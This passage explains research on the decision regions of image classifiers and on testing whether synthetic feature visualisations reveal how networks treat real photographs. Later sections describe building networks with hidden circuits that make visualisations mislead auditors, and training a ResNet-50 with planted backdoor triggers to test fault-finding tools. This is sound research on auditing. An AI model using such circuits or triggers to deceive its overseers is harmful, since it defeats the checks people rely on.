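Gordon's theorem implies that a random cut of dimension d will probably miss the region if its width w is well below √(D − d), so frequent hits in the searches mean that the region is wide. Fort and colleagues place the transition from missing to hitting at w² = D − d, as for flat sets. The theorem alone gives a weaker bound. If half of all 20-dimensional cuts reached a region in 3,072 dimensions, the theorem would imply that w² is at least about 2,430, while the flat-set rule gives 3,052.

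For a ResNet with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, all ten classes had an effective dimension above 3,000 out of 3,072. Fewer than 72 random directions were therefore enough to get from a photograph of something else to any class. Photographs within one class vary in far fewer ways, with about 98 directions accounting for 90% of the variance in their pixel values.

Fixing all ten class probabilities exactly imposes only nine conditions, because the probabilities sum to one. If those conditions described a flat set, it would have 3,063 of the input space's 3,072 dimensions. High dimension counts are therefore not very surprising, and the differences between networks are more informative.

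### How training changes the dimension

When Fort and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels, it learned all its training labels, but its decision regions had clearly lower dimension. Networks trained on larger parts of the dataset, from 250 images up to all 50,000, had higher-dimensional regions, even though each network fitted its training images perfectly. Wider networks also had higher-dimensional regions.

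The dimension didn't rise steadily during training. High-confidence images became hard to find after a short period, and the dimension grew again towards the end. Fort and colleagues don't settle on a cause. Two networks with the same design but different initial weights gave consistent dimensions, so the pattern is unlikely to come from a single unusual run.

Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, were the exception, because they are usually more accurate than their members but their regions had fewer dimensions. For the average probability of a class to exceed 50%, several members must give that class a substantial probability. If an image must meet 30 conditions for one network, and the networks' conditions are unrelated, it must meet about 90 for three. This rule fitted small ensembles well. An image that makes one network certain therefore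 often leaves the others uncertain, which agrees with the finding that fooling images made for one network don't always fool others.

Networks with higher-dimensional regions also tended to lose less accuracy on noisy or corrupted photographs. But the networks varied in width, which affects both accuracy and dimension, so the correlation doesn't prove that higher-dimensional regions make a network robust.

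### High dimension without large volume

A region can have a high effective dimension and almost no volume. One example is the set of images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 in which 20 particular values lie within 0.005 of 0.5 and the other 3,052 are free. This region fills 0.01^20, or 10^(−40), of the space of valid images, so random sampling would almost never find it. A random 20-dimensional cut still meets it if pixel values can go outside the range 0 to 1.

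A region's effective dimension can also be lower than its true dimension. A solid ball of radius r extends in all 3,072 dimensions, but from a starting image at distance R from its centre, its effective dimension is only about 3,072 × (r/R)². If R is twice r, the effective dimension is about 768, and a random cut through the starting image would need about 2,304 dimensions to hit the ball. Because effective dimension depends on where the search starts, Fort and colleagues average over many starting images.

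The cut in the first example may meet the thin region only at an array with pixel values far outside the range from 0 to 1. The procedure Fort and colleagues describe doesn't restrict θ to keep pixel values in this range, and ReLU networks become certain far from the data in almost every direction. Some of the successful searches may therefore have ended at arrays that aren't images. Repeating the measurement with clipped pixels would test this.

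Random sampling can measure a region's volume directly, but only if the region is fairly large. If none of 10,000 random images gets a given label with high confidence, the region's share of the distribution they were drawn from is probably below 0.03%, but the sample can't distinguish a share of 10^(−5) from one of 10^(−40).

A lemma in the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, by Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), gives one reason why random images can miss whole regions. Suppose a network's output lies between 0 and 1, and crossing the full diagonal of the space of n-pixel images could change it by at most L. For an image of uniformly random pixels, the output is within t of its median with probability at least

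1 − L exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

With n = 3,072, L = 5 and t = 0.1, this is over 99.98%, so nearly all images of static would get almost the same probability for any given class, however the classifier behaves elsewhere in the input space.

Ordinary classifiers probably don't satisfy such a strict limit. If a change of length 1 somewhere in the input space can take a probability from 0 to 1, L must be at least 55, and the formula guarantees nothing at t = 0.1. The lemma still illustrates how a smooth network can have regions that matter for photographs but occupy almost none of the volume.

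### Paths between images with the same label

Two endpoints with the same label could lie in one connected region or in separate regions. If we can find a continuous path between them on which the label never changes, they are in the same region. Failing to find such a path doesn't prove that the regions are separate, because the search may have missed one.

Fawzi and colleagues looked for such paths in CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Their algorithm works as follows:

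1. Take the midpoint of the two images. If it has a different label, make the smallest change that restores the right one.
2. Sample points along the straight segments from the midpoint to each image.
3. If any sampled point has the wrong label, repeat the procedure on each segment.

They tested 1,000 pairs in each of three settings. The first paired two photographs. The second paired a photograph with an adversarial image, made by slightly altering a photograph of something else until the classifier gave it the same label. The third replaced the altered photograph with an altered random image, similar to what a pixel search from noise produces. The algorithm found a path for every pair, and the paths were nearly straight.

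The regions aren't convex, though. A random mixture of two photographs with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but a mixture of five or more usually did not. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar result for test photographs of ships. The straight line between two photographs stayed in the "ship" region for 89% of pairs, and a chain of such lines connected each of the other pairs.

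A network's decision regions can be connected because of its architecture rather than its training. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) discusses a theorem under which some networks without wide layers can only have connected regions. One condition is that the activation function always increases and can output any number. ReLU does not meet this condition because it turns every negative input into zero.

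### Barriers in confidence

A path between two images can keep the same label while the classifier's confidence drops far. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) asked whether two images that the classifier labels confidently can be joined without such a drop. They measured the cross-entropy loss −ln p, where p is the probability of the shared class, and set a limit of 0.001, which keeps p above 99.9%.

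The researchers started with two ImageNet photographs, A and C, that GoogLeNet classified with very low loss. They computed the loss at 1,000 points on the line between them and picked the point B where it was highest. They then used the Adam optimiser to lower the loss at B over 1,024 steps, moving B only at right angles to the line and penalising large changes and fine detail. This gave a new point B′, and the path became A to B′ to C. If the loss was still too high on part of the path, they repeated the procedure there.

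The change from B to B′ was hard to see. Its largest pixel value was between 1% and 5% of the largest value in the picture. The detour therefore works much like an adversarial attack. Halfway along the detour, the picture still looks like two photographs laid over each other, but a faint pattern makes the classifier assign the label with high confidence.

To measure typical barriers, Vrabel and colleagues compared 5,000 pairs of photographs with 5,000 pairs containing one photograph and one adversarial image. The table gives the highest loss on the straight line between the two images, and how far it rises above the loss at the end with the higher loss.

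| Pair | Peak loss, mean | Peak loss, median | Rise, mean | Rise, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Photograph and adversarial image | 5.82 | 5.99 | 5.19 | 5.30 |

A loss of 2.27 corresponds to a probability of about 10%, and 5.82 to about 0.3%. For pairs of photographs, much of the peak loss comes from the photographs themselves. The photograph with the higher loss in each pair averaged 1.27, so the classifier was often unsure of it before any mixing. The rise in loss is therefore a fairer comparison than the peak, and the median rise is about 11 times as large for adversarial pairs as for pairs of photographs.

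A likely reason is that mixing weakens the adversarial pattern. Halfway along the line, only half of the pattern remains, along with half of the original picture of a different object. Fawzi and colleagues offer a complementary explanation. For each of two small CIFAR-10 networks, they found 200 directions to which the network was especially sensitive. In one of the networks, these directions contained about 41% of the squared length of a typical adversarial change, 6% of that of a random change, and 1% of that of the difference between two photographs, so moving from one photograph towards another mostly avoids the directions that change the label.

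The endpoint of an unconstrained entropy search should behave more like the adversarial image, because its label usually depends on a similar faint pattern. We expect a high barrier on the straight line from the endpoint to a photograph of the same class, and a path with a few bends that avoids the barrier. Paths between adversarial images and photographs needed more rounds of repair than paths between two photographs, but the repairs succeeded.

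### Synthetic images and untrained networks

Vrabel and colleagues also connected two synthetic images that GoogLeNet labelled "golf ball" with almost zero loss. One partly resembled a golf ball, and the other contained only fine patterns. A single detour in the path removed the barrier between them. The searches that made these images used a feature-visualisation objective instead of entropy or cross-entropy, but the result is relevant to any search that ends at a similar image because it shows that a recognisable image and a noisy one can belong to the same connected high-confidence region.

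The next test used a ResNet18 with random weights. Two synthetic images that it classified confidently were also connected by a path of four straight segments, along which the loss stayed below 0.001. The same test could not be completed on an untrained GoogLeNet because the searches for confident images failed to converge. In a separate experiment that followed a ResNet18 through training, average barriers between synthetic images fell early on, then levelled off and became more variable.

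If an untrained network has connected regions, training can't be the only cause. Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that high-dimensional geometry is the cause, and support this with percolation theory, the study of how randomly filled cells join into clusters. They divide the input space into cubes small enough that the network's output barely changes within each one, and label each cube by its range of outputs. The output therefore barely changes along a path through cubes with the same label.

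In a two-dimensional square grid, about 59% of cells must be filled before a cluster spans the whole grid. In 3,072 dimensions, each cube has 6,144 neighbours. Even if only 1% of cubes have a given label, a cube has about 61 neighbours with that label, so dead ends are rare. Under these assumptions, the chance that two inputs with similar outputs are disconnected shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows.

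The conjecture remains unproved. Vrabel and colleagues give what they call a proof sketch, in which they assume that cubes get their labels independently, although neighbouring inputs to a network have similar outputs. They expect this similarity to make connection more likely, but do not prove it. The conjecture also covers only networks with random weights. Vrabel and colleagues speculate that training favours simple functions, which would account for the nearly straight paths in trained networks.

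Connected decision regions are weak evidence that a classifier has learned one coherent concept for each label. If a slight change can give almost any image almost any label, then wherever a path leaves a region, an algorithm can bring it back by slightly changing the images there, whatever those images show.

### Loops and holes

A connected region can still contain a hole. A flat ring is connected, but a loop around its centre can't shrink to a point without leaving the ring. Swaminathan and Akgün tested for such holes. They chose four images with the same label, joined them into a loop with paths like those of Fawzi and colleagues, and tried to fill the loop with a surface on which the label never changed. Where a patch of the surface contained the wrong label, they divided it into four smaller patches and altered any mislabelled new corners. They also accepted a patch if its corners had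 the right label and differed by no more than half a brightness level per pixel.

They tested 1,000 loops on each of six ImageNet classifiers, including two transformers, and filled all 6,000. An unbent patch was enough to fill 6.5% to 41.5% of the loops, depending on the classifier.

On CIFAR-100, Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for networks with random weights. The other 643 reached the limit on subdivision, so a surface may still exist for them. A random network tends to give nearly every image the same label, so they first subtracted each logit's average over the test images. The subtraction changes the classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

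In a test on an artificial region with a known hole, the method correctly failed to fill the loop when the hole's radius was at least the half-level threshold, but it missed holes with a radius of half that threshold or less. In a closer check of two finished surfaces, 8,444 of 8,450 sampled points had the right label. The results are therefore consistent with regions that have no holes at this resolution, but they don't prove that no holes exist. The loops also passed through photographs, so a search endpoint far from any photograph could lie in a part of the region the loops didn't explore.

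### Finding the boundary

If the two ends of a line have different labels, the line must cross a boundary, which we can find by bisection. We classify the midpoint, keep the half of the line whose ends have different labels, and repeat. Each step halves the uncertainty in the boundary's position, so 20 steps reduce it by a factor of about a million.

The three-class example with two pixels shows the procedure. Its logits are x1, x2 and −x1 − x2. The line starts at (0.9, −0.5), which has the first label, and ends at (−1, −1), which has the third.

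| Fraction of the way along | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Third | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | First | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | Third | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | Third | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | First | 0.28125 and 0.3125 |

The exact position is 0.302. Bisection finds only one crossing, but a line through a real network's regions may have several. Classifying about 100 evenly spaced points along the line before bisecting shows where the labels change, although very thin regions may fall between the points.

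In a random direction, the crossing point is usually much further away than the nearest boundary. Suppose a flat boundary lies 0.3 from an image with 3,072 values. A typical random direction that points towards the boundary is almost parallel to it, so the distance along that direction is about 0.3 × √3,072, or 17. A long distance from an endpoint to the boundary in one direction therefore doesn't mean that the label is stable.

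The other approach is to search for an input where classes tie. Fort and colleagues set a target of 50% for each of two classes and zero for the rest, then minimised the cross-entropy between this target and the prediction. The gradient for logit j is p_j − t_j, where p_j is the predicted probability and t_j is the target probability, so the gradient is zero for every logit only when the prediction matches the target. The lowest possible loss for this target is ln 2, so a stopping rule based on the loss has to use ln 2 instead of zero. Using targets of a third for each of three classes, or a tenth for each of ten, produces images where more classes meet.

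A tie at 50% each is only one kind of boundary point. Two classes can also tie at 30% each, with the rest of the probability spread over the other classes, and this search would move past such a point. Maximising the entropy would not help find a particular boundary either, since it leads towards a tie between all the classes.

### Boundary distances near photographs

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) used bisection to map the surroundings of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and continued until they had as many as 50 directions. They then drew 100 random directions from the space these spanned and bisected along each one.

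The boundary stayed close in all of these directions. Its distance from the image grew smoothly and slowly with the number of dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. This is evidence against the older idea that adversarial images are isolated points or the tips of sharp spikes. The label changes close to an image in many directions, and these directions can be combined.

Paiton and colleagues left out boundary points with pixels outside the valid range. The points they kept covered as little as 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. If the missing points tend to be further away, the typical distance is larger than reported.

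The training method affected the boundary's curvature and its distance from the images much more than the architecture or the accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and made it flatter. Near photographs, the boundary of an ordinary network tends to bend away from the image. Fawzi and colleagues had also found this, although Paiton and colleagues say their method corrects errors in earlier curvature measurements.

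The researchers also recorded which labels lay across the boundary. Adversarial training spread these neighbouring labels more evenly for all ten classes except birds and ships. The researchers interpret this as a weaker link between being neighbours and having related meanings. This complicates the argument that robust classifiers have human-like boundaries, because people would expect a deer to be closer to a horse than to an aeroplane. The changes to a robust classifier's images may still look meaningful even if they lead to less closely related classes.

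### Two-dimensional slices

A planar slice shows boundaries and distances together. To draw one through three images A, B and C, we use the direction from A to B as the horizontal axis. The vertical axis is the direction from A to C minus its horizontal component, which makes the axes perpendicular. If both axis vectors have length 1, distances on the page match distances in image space. A grid of 200 by 200 points requires 40,000 classifications. Plotting entropy as well as the label shows where the classifier is certain and where it divides its probability among several classes.

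A useful plane for studying an entropy search passes through the starting image, the endpoint and a photograph with the same label as the endpoint. It shows whether the search crossed a boundary and whether the straight line from the endpoint to the photograph passes through a region with a different label.

A slice is more faithful than a projection, which maps the whole space onto a page. As Paiton and colleagues point out, a projection can put different images at the same point and distort the distances between images, and it may be impossible to recover an image from a point on the page.

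Somepalli and colleagues compared networks by plotting their decision regions. The boundaries differed visibly between architectures but were similar across training runs of the same architecture. Very narrow and very wide networks had relatively few regions, which were highly reproducible across runs.

Fort and colleagues seem to disagree, because regions from separately trained networks looked randomly oriented in the random slice they published. Both findings can be right if networks agree on inputs near photographs, where training constrains them, and differ elsewhere. Pictures of one plane are therefore a poor basis for judging how reproducible the whole partition is.

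Slices can also make a connected region look broken. A curved tube cut by a plane may appear as two separate discs. In the slice by Fawzi and colleagues, the straight line crossed four other regions, but a bent path joined the same endpoints by going around them. Finding out whether two patches of the same colour join up outside the plane requires a path search.

A random plane can also miss a class completely. If a search needs 20 random directions to reach a class, a plane, which has only two, will rarely reach it. Choosing a plane that contains the endpoint avoids this problem, but the picture then gives little information about how common such endpoints are.

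### Different images with the same output

Adversarial examples show that a classifier can be too sensitive, changing its label when the picture hardly changes. The opposite fault is excessive invariance, where the output stays the same even though the picture changes completely. Vrabel and colleagues cite 2019 work on excessive invariance by Jacobsen and colleagues, and a later study of "blind spots" by Balasubramanian and colleagues. A blind spot is an image that looks like it belongs to a different class from a reference image but gets the same prediction. The classifier's confidence also stays the same all along the straight line between the two images.

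The two-pixel classifier with classes A and B has this fault. Its output depends only on the difference in brightness between the two pixels, so it assigns the same probabilities to (0.1, 0), which is nearly black, and (1, 0.9), which is nearly white.

Some invariance is unavoidable. Within one linear region of a ReLU network with 3,072 inputs and ten classes, the probabilities depend on at most nine linear combinations of pixel values, so at least 3,063 independent directions leave every probability unchanged. A good classifier needs many of these invariances, because changing the background in a picture of a dog shouldn't change the predicted class. The invariance is excessive when it includes changes that people would say alter the object.

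We can look for such changes by moving from a photograph towards an image of another class in small steps. From each step, we remove the component along the gradient of the original class's logit lead. This keeps the lead roughly constant, and occasional corrections can stop it from drifting. If the picture comes to look like the second class while the classifier still assigns the original label with high confidence, we have found a blind spot.

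Model metamers, which Feather and colleagues studied in 2023, are different images that produce the same response in a model. If h(x) is the list of activations at a chosen layer and x_ref is a reference image, a search for a metamer minimises

‖h(x) − h(x_ref)‖²

over the pixels of x, usually starting from noise. The choice of layer decides how strict the match is. If two images match exactly at an early layer of a network without random components, they match at every later layer too, because each layer depends only on the one before it. A match at the output says nothing about the earlier layers.

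Two endpoints of an entropy search with the same label and almost zero entropy have nearly the same softmax output, so they are approximate metamers at that layer. Their logits may still be very different, as they were for the altered fox photographs labelled "radio". A metamer search that matches an earlier layer is therefore a stricter test of whether the network processes a noisy endpoint like a photograph of the class. If the endpoint's activations at that layer differ widely from the photograph's, the network reaches the same label for the two images through different internal processing.

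## Checking whether the images explain behaviour on real inputs

An image that makes a classifier certain doesn't necessarily show how the classifier recognises photographs. If an endpoint labelled "baseball" contains red stitching, the classifier may rely on stitching in photographs too, or it may be responding to a faint pattern that no photograph contains. Researchers have developed several tests to tell these cases apart, some using only the network and a set of photographs and others using human participants. Most can be applied to any finished image with a label, including an entropy endpoint. The published scores don't apply to entropy endpoints, because they come from targeted searches, often on units inside a network rather than classes.

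### Comparing internal activations

The easiest check is to measure how similar an endpoint's activations inside the network are to those of photographs with the same label. This differs from a metamer search, which forces such activations to match.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, ran the comparison on GoogLeNet, using class images made with the standard Fourier method. At each layer they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks each image's activations from lowest to highest and then correlates the two sets of ranks. They rescaled the result as

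(s − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff),

where s is the similarity between a synthetic image and photographs of its class, s_same is the similarity between photographs of one class, and s_diff is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other.

The score was roughly zero through the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, a photograph of a cat was no more similar to a synthetic cat than to a photograph of a pizza. Low scores in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat can also have unnatural colours and textures. But scores were also low in the middle layers, which researchers associate with parts of objects. Scores rose in the last third, as we would expect, because the search raises a class logit and the activations just before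 the output have to support that class.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes photographs. They caution that a high score would not prove that the images do, since two images can produce similar activations for different reasons. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the activations, so it is still 1 if every activation is ten times as large for the endpoint as for the photograph. It helps to report a measure of absolute difference as well.

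### Networks built to mislead a search

To show how far a visualisation and a network's behaviour can come apart, Geirhos and colleagues built networks that produce misleading images on purpose. In one example, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but a search on it produces a doughnut. The circuit combines an existing doughnut unit D, an existing feather unit F and a detector z, which is 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. The new unit's activation is

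A = max(0, D − kz) + max(0, F + kz − k),

where k is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F. Suppose D = 8, F = 3 and k = 100. For a synthetic image, the first part is 8 and the second is zero, so A equals D. For a photograph, the first part is zero and the second is 3, so A equals F.

The detector was right on 99.49% of test images. Its task is easy because a search that starts from noise never produces anything like a photograph. When Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer, they could make the search for each class produce another class's picture, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

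An entropy search would be especially vulnerable to this manipulation. Shuffling the logits doesn't change the entropy, so as long as the detector classifies every image in the search as synthetic, the search would end at the same image as on the original network, but with the wrong class name. Starting from photographs as well as noise might reveal the manipulation, because the detector would classify the first images as natural. Geirhos and colleagues assume that the auditor can't change the starting point.

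Their other method, which doesn't need a detector, relies on the fact that synthetic images usually produce much larger activations than photographs do. They added units that stay at zero for every training image and become active only at those unusually high levels. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Such sabotage may be rare, but a mathematical result in the same work also applies to ordinary networks. Suppose an image has one pixel, and a class has probability 0 when the pixel is black and 1 when it is white. In one network, the probability stays at 0 until mid-grey and then climbs to 1, while in another it climbs to 1 by mid-grey and stays there. A search for the most and least activating images can return the same two images for both networks, even though the probability at mid-grey is 0 in the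 first and 1 in the second. Someone who knows only those images and their scores can do no better in the worst case than guess a probability of 0.5 at mid-grey.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, extreme images cannot guarantee correct predictions of a network's behaviour elsewhere. This is true even for functions known always to rise or always to fall. Knowing that the function is convex reduces the guaranteed worst-case error only from half of its range to a quarter. The images may still be useful on the networks people actually train, and experiments can measure whether they are.

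### A reply with more natural activations

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) argue that the mismatch in activations comes from how the images are made. Their method adjusts pixels directly instead of Fourier coefficients. It starts from random noise and first changes the image until the classifier gives every class about the same probability. It then uses Adam to raise one class's logit, while penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and applying large random changes of scale, rotation and position. They call the result a prototype.

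They compared prototypes for 11 ImageNet classes with the average activations of 100 photographs per class. The table shows rank correlations with that average, taken over all the layers.

| Image | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

They also measured absolute differences in activation, which take size into account. By this measure, the prototypes were closer to the class average than individual photographs were in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of GoogLeNet.

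The prototypes do seem to improve on the standard method. For three example classes on ResNet-18, they had correlations of 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54, compared with 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31 for the standard method's images. An image found by adjusting pixels therefore doesn't necessarily produce unnatural activations.

Generic images correlate more strongly with an average, so the prototypes' higher correlations do not show that they are more natural than photographs. Suppose the activations for each photograph are a pattern shared by the class plus equally strong variation of its own. A photograph would then have a correlation of about 0.70 with the average of 100 others. An image that produced only the shared pattern would have a correlation above 0.99, but only because it lacks the variation that every real photograph has.

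The rescaled scores also exaggerate small differences. The formula gives a score of 1.44 for the ResNet-18 averages, where the similarity is 0.04 higher than for same-class photographs. Tagade and Rumbelow report that the raw similarities are close together through most of the network and separate only near the end, so high scores in the early layers depend on very small differences.

They chose the random transformations by trying 125 combinations and keeping the one with the highest similarity score. This makes the score a less independent test, although they tuned the transformations on goldfish, which was not among the 11 test classes, and the result also held on a second network. They acknowledge they have no answer to fooling circuits. They reply to the theorems by arguing that test sets have the same weakness, since two models can perform identically on a test set and differ on the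 next input. That is a reasonable defence of using prototypes alongside other evidence, but it doesn't show that a particular prototype is a good guide to the model's behaviour.

### Testing a prediction on photographs

If an image seems to reveal what a classifier relies on, we can turn that impression into a prediction and test it. Tagade and Rumbelow did this with two related classes, "academic gown" and "mortarboard" (the flat graduation cap). ResNet-18's prototype for the gown prominently showed a light-skinned face, while the face in the mortarboard prototype was much weaker. They made two predictions:

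- The classifier would recognise academic gowns more often on lighter-skinned people.
- It would tend to mistake a mortarboard for an academic gown if the photograph included a face.

For the gowns, they collected 50 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 50 of darker-skinned people from the internet, matching image quality and setting as well as they could. Accuracy was 72.5% for the lighter-skinned group and 60% for the darker-skinned group. With 50 photographs in each group, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +31 points, so chance could explain it. A score of 72.5% is also impossible with exactly 50 photographs, so the number tested must have been different. The training photographs do overrepresent lighter-skinned people, which makes the prediction plausible, but a researcher could have made it by looking at those photographs.

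The evidence for the mortarboard prediction is better. None of the photographs showed a gown.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Average probability of "mortarboard" | Average probability of "academic gown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortarboard without a face | 92.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Mortarboard with a face | 70.5% | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The accuracy gap of nearly 22 points would be unlikely to arise by chance with 50 photographs per group. The extra probability also went to the class that the prototypes had suggested.

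Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the face. A mortarboard on someone's head may also be smaller in the picture, seen from a different angle, or next to shoulders and clothing. To separate these causes, the researcher could cover the face in one copy of a photograph and an equally large part of the background in another, then compare how much the gown's probability changes. If covering the face changes it more across many photographs, the classifier is using the face or something close to it.

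The same procedure works for an entropy endpoint. Someone who sees stitching in an image labelled "baseball" could remove the stitching from photographs of baseballs and add it to photographs of plain white balls. They should record their prediction before anyone sees the results, because an ambiguous picture can suggest many cues, and testing all of them will eventually produce a match.

### Do the images help people predict a network?

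A researcher who knows a network well may read more into a synthetic image than it shows. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, therefore tested how well people could predict activations from such images. They used feature maps from GoogLeNet, each consisting of one filter's outputs across the whole picture. Participants saw reference images that activated a feature map strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

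In an experiment, ten people were 82% accurate with synthetic references and 92% accurate with photographs that strongly or weakly activated the same feature map. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any references, their accuracy was close to chance, so the synthetic images did contain useful information, though less than the photographs.

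A second experiment, with 23 people, confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and non-experts. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, their accuracy was about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

Photographs have an advantage here because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people usually want to know how a network behaves on natural images, so the comparison matches how the explanations would be used. In each test pair, one photograph activated the feature map very strongly and the other very weakly. Choosing between two photographs with similar activations would be harder.

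People can succeed at that task by matching overall appearance, without knowing which detail matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), participants instead saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different 16% or so of the picture. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. The study assigned 50 people to each kind of reference.

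| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, mixed sets or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Participants scored 60% without references, evidently because they guessed that covering the main object would matter. A simple rule based on that idea scored 63%, as did a rule that chose the copy whose square covered the less varied area. The synthetic images improved on no references by only seven or eight points and had no significant advantage over photographs, so comparing them only with chance makes them look more helpful than they were. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

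Newer methods may do better, as MACO images did when Fel and colleagues used the same covered-square task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes that experiment, suggests repeating it with directions that combine many neurons, since single neurons may not be the right units to explain.

Görgün and colleagues' 2025 study of VITAL gave participants three tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest was to rate how well an image matched a given word, which partly gives away the answer. The next was to compare images of internal neurons with photographs that activate them, and the hardest was to describe an image without help. Descriptions of VITAL images were closer to the intended class by more than 0.2 in median similarity. The description task suits an entropy search best, because people can name the object before they learn the classifier's label. However, recognising the object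 doesn't show that they can predict the classifier's output.

Photographs aren't always available for comparison. *ProDG* (2026) generates prototypes from a frozen model's weights for settings such as healthcare, where privacy rules can prevent access to the training data. A synthetic image could then be useful even if a photograph would be more helpful. Anyone with suitable data, such as the developer, can still test the method against photographs first.

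### Looking for planted faults

A synthetic image could be most valuable when it reveals a fault that photographs in the test set would miss. It is hard to measure success at this on an ordinary network, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, solved the problem by planting faults themselves. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a small number of altered examples, so that it learned to connect 12 triggers with the wrong classes:

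- Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that caused the label "bullfrog".
- Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, which caused "ice cream".
- Four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which caused "cicada".

The patches caused the wrong label in 92–98% of test photographs, the styles in 82–100%, and the objects in 31–43%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 points.

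Casper and colleagues used nine methods to search for each trigger. They generated 100 images with each method and kept the ten with the best scores. They then asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each person saw images from either one method or all nine.

No method let people find the triggers more than half the time. Four methods performed best. One used pattern-making networks, like those of Nguyen and colleagues, to search for images that raise the class logit. Two used image generators to produce patches that change a classifier's answer on many photographs. The fourth looked for real image patches that the network represents similarly to such synthetic patches. The standard Fourier images did not convincingly help people find the triggers, and no method was generally successful on style triggers.

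The network and its faults were the same in every comparison, so the differences must come from the methods. A picture without a fork is therefore weak evidence that the classifier doesn't misuse forks. People were most accurate on average when they saw the images from all nine methods, though the improvement over the best single method was not statistically significant.

Casper and colleagues point out that real faults may be harder to find, since networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly. The eight options also made the task easier, because a person who recognised something vaguely fork-like could choose "fork". But 12 faults are a small sample, and a method that fails on them could still be useful for something else.

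The participants also saw images made for the affected class. An entropy search may never reach that class, "cicada", in which case it can't reveal the fork.

*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) tested four more entries in the same way, including a version of prototype generation that encouraged varied images. Tagade and Rumbelow warned that this method might miss a trigger if the network had learned many ordinary features for the same class. Larger batches and careful tuning could help, but would make the method hard to use on a large scale. Tuning is also difficult when nobody knows what the trigger looks like.

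### Training a student on the images

Synthetic images can contain information about classes even if people can't recognise anything in them. One test is to train a new network, called a student, only on synthetic images and the original network's outputs for them. If the student classifies real photographs correctly, it must have learned something about the classes.

Chen and colleagues developed a method of this kind, DAFL (data-free learning). It trains a generator instead of searching for each image separately, because a student needs a great many images. The generator minimises

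one-hot loss + α × activation term + β × balance term.

The one-hot loss favours images that the network classifies with certainty, and the balance term favours a variety of classes across the batch. The activation term favours strong responses in the network's last feature layer, on the assumption that real images produce stronger responses than random ones. The student learns by minimising the cross-entropy between its probabilities and the original network's.

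For handwritten digits, the original network was 98.91% accurate. The student had about a quarter as many weights.

| Images used to train the student | Accuracy on real digits |
|---|---|
| Real digits, with the original network's outputs | 98.91% |
| Real digits, with ordinary labels | 98.65% |
| DAFL images | 98.20% |
| Digits from another dataset | 94.56% |
| Normally distributed noise | 88.01% |

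On photographs, students trained without real data reached 92.22% on CIFAR-10 and 74.47% on CIFAR-100.

The DAFL student scored within a percentage point of the one trained on real digits, so it learned something from the images that applies to real inputs. The original network's high confidence in the images can't show this on its own. But the student trained on noise also reached 88% accuracy, though its training images contained no recognisable digits. It could learn from noise because the original network's probabilities describe how that network responds to every input, including meaningless ones.

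In a linear classifier, the difference in log probability between any two classes is a weighted sum of 784 pixels plus a constant, so there are 785 unknowns. The outputs for 785 different images of static are normally enough to solve for all of them. A linear student could then match the original's probabilities exactly on every real digit without having seen one. Deep networks aren't this simple, but a student's accuracy still reflects the images and the outputs together, so it can't show which visible features carry the information.

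A researcher could test the entropy endpoints by training a student network on them and comparing it with students trained on the same number of starting images and real photographs, all using the original network's outputs as targets. The output for an endpoint with almost zero entropy gives little information beyond the top label, while the probabilities for the starting noise may be more informative, so it would make sense to repeat the comparison using only top labels.

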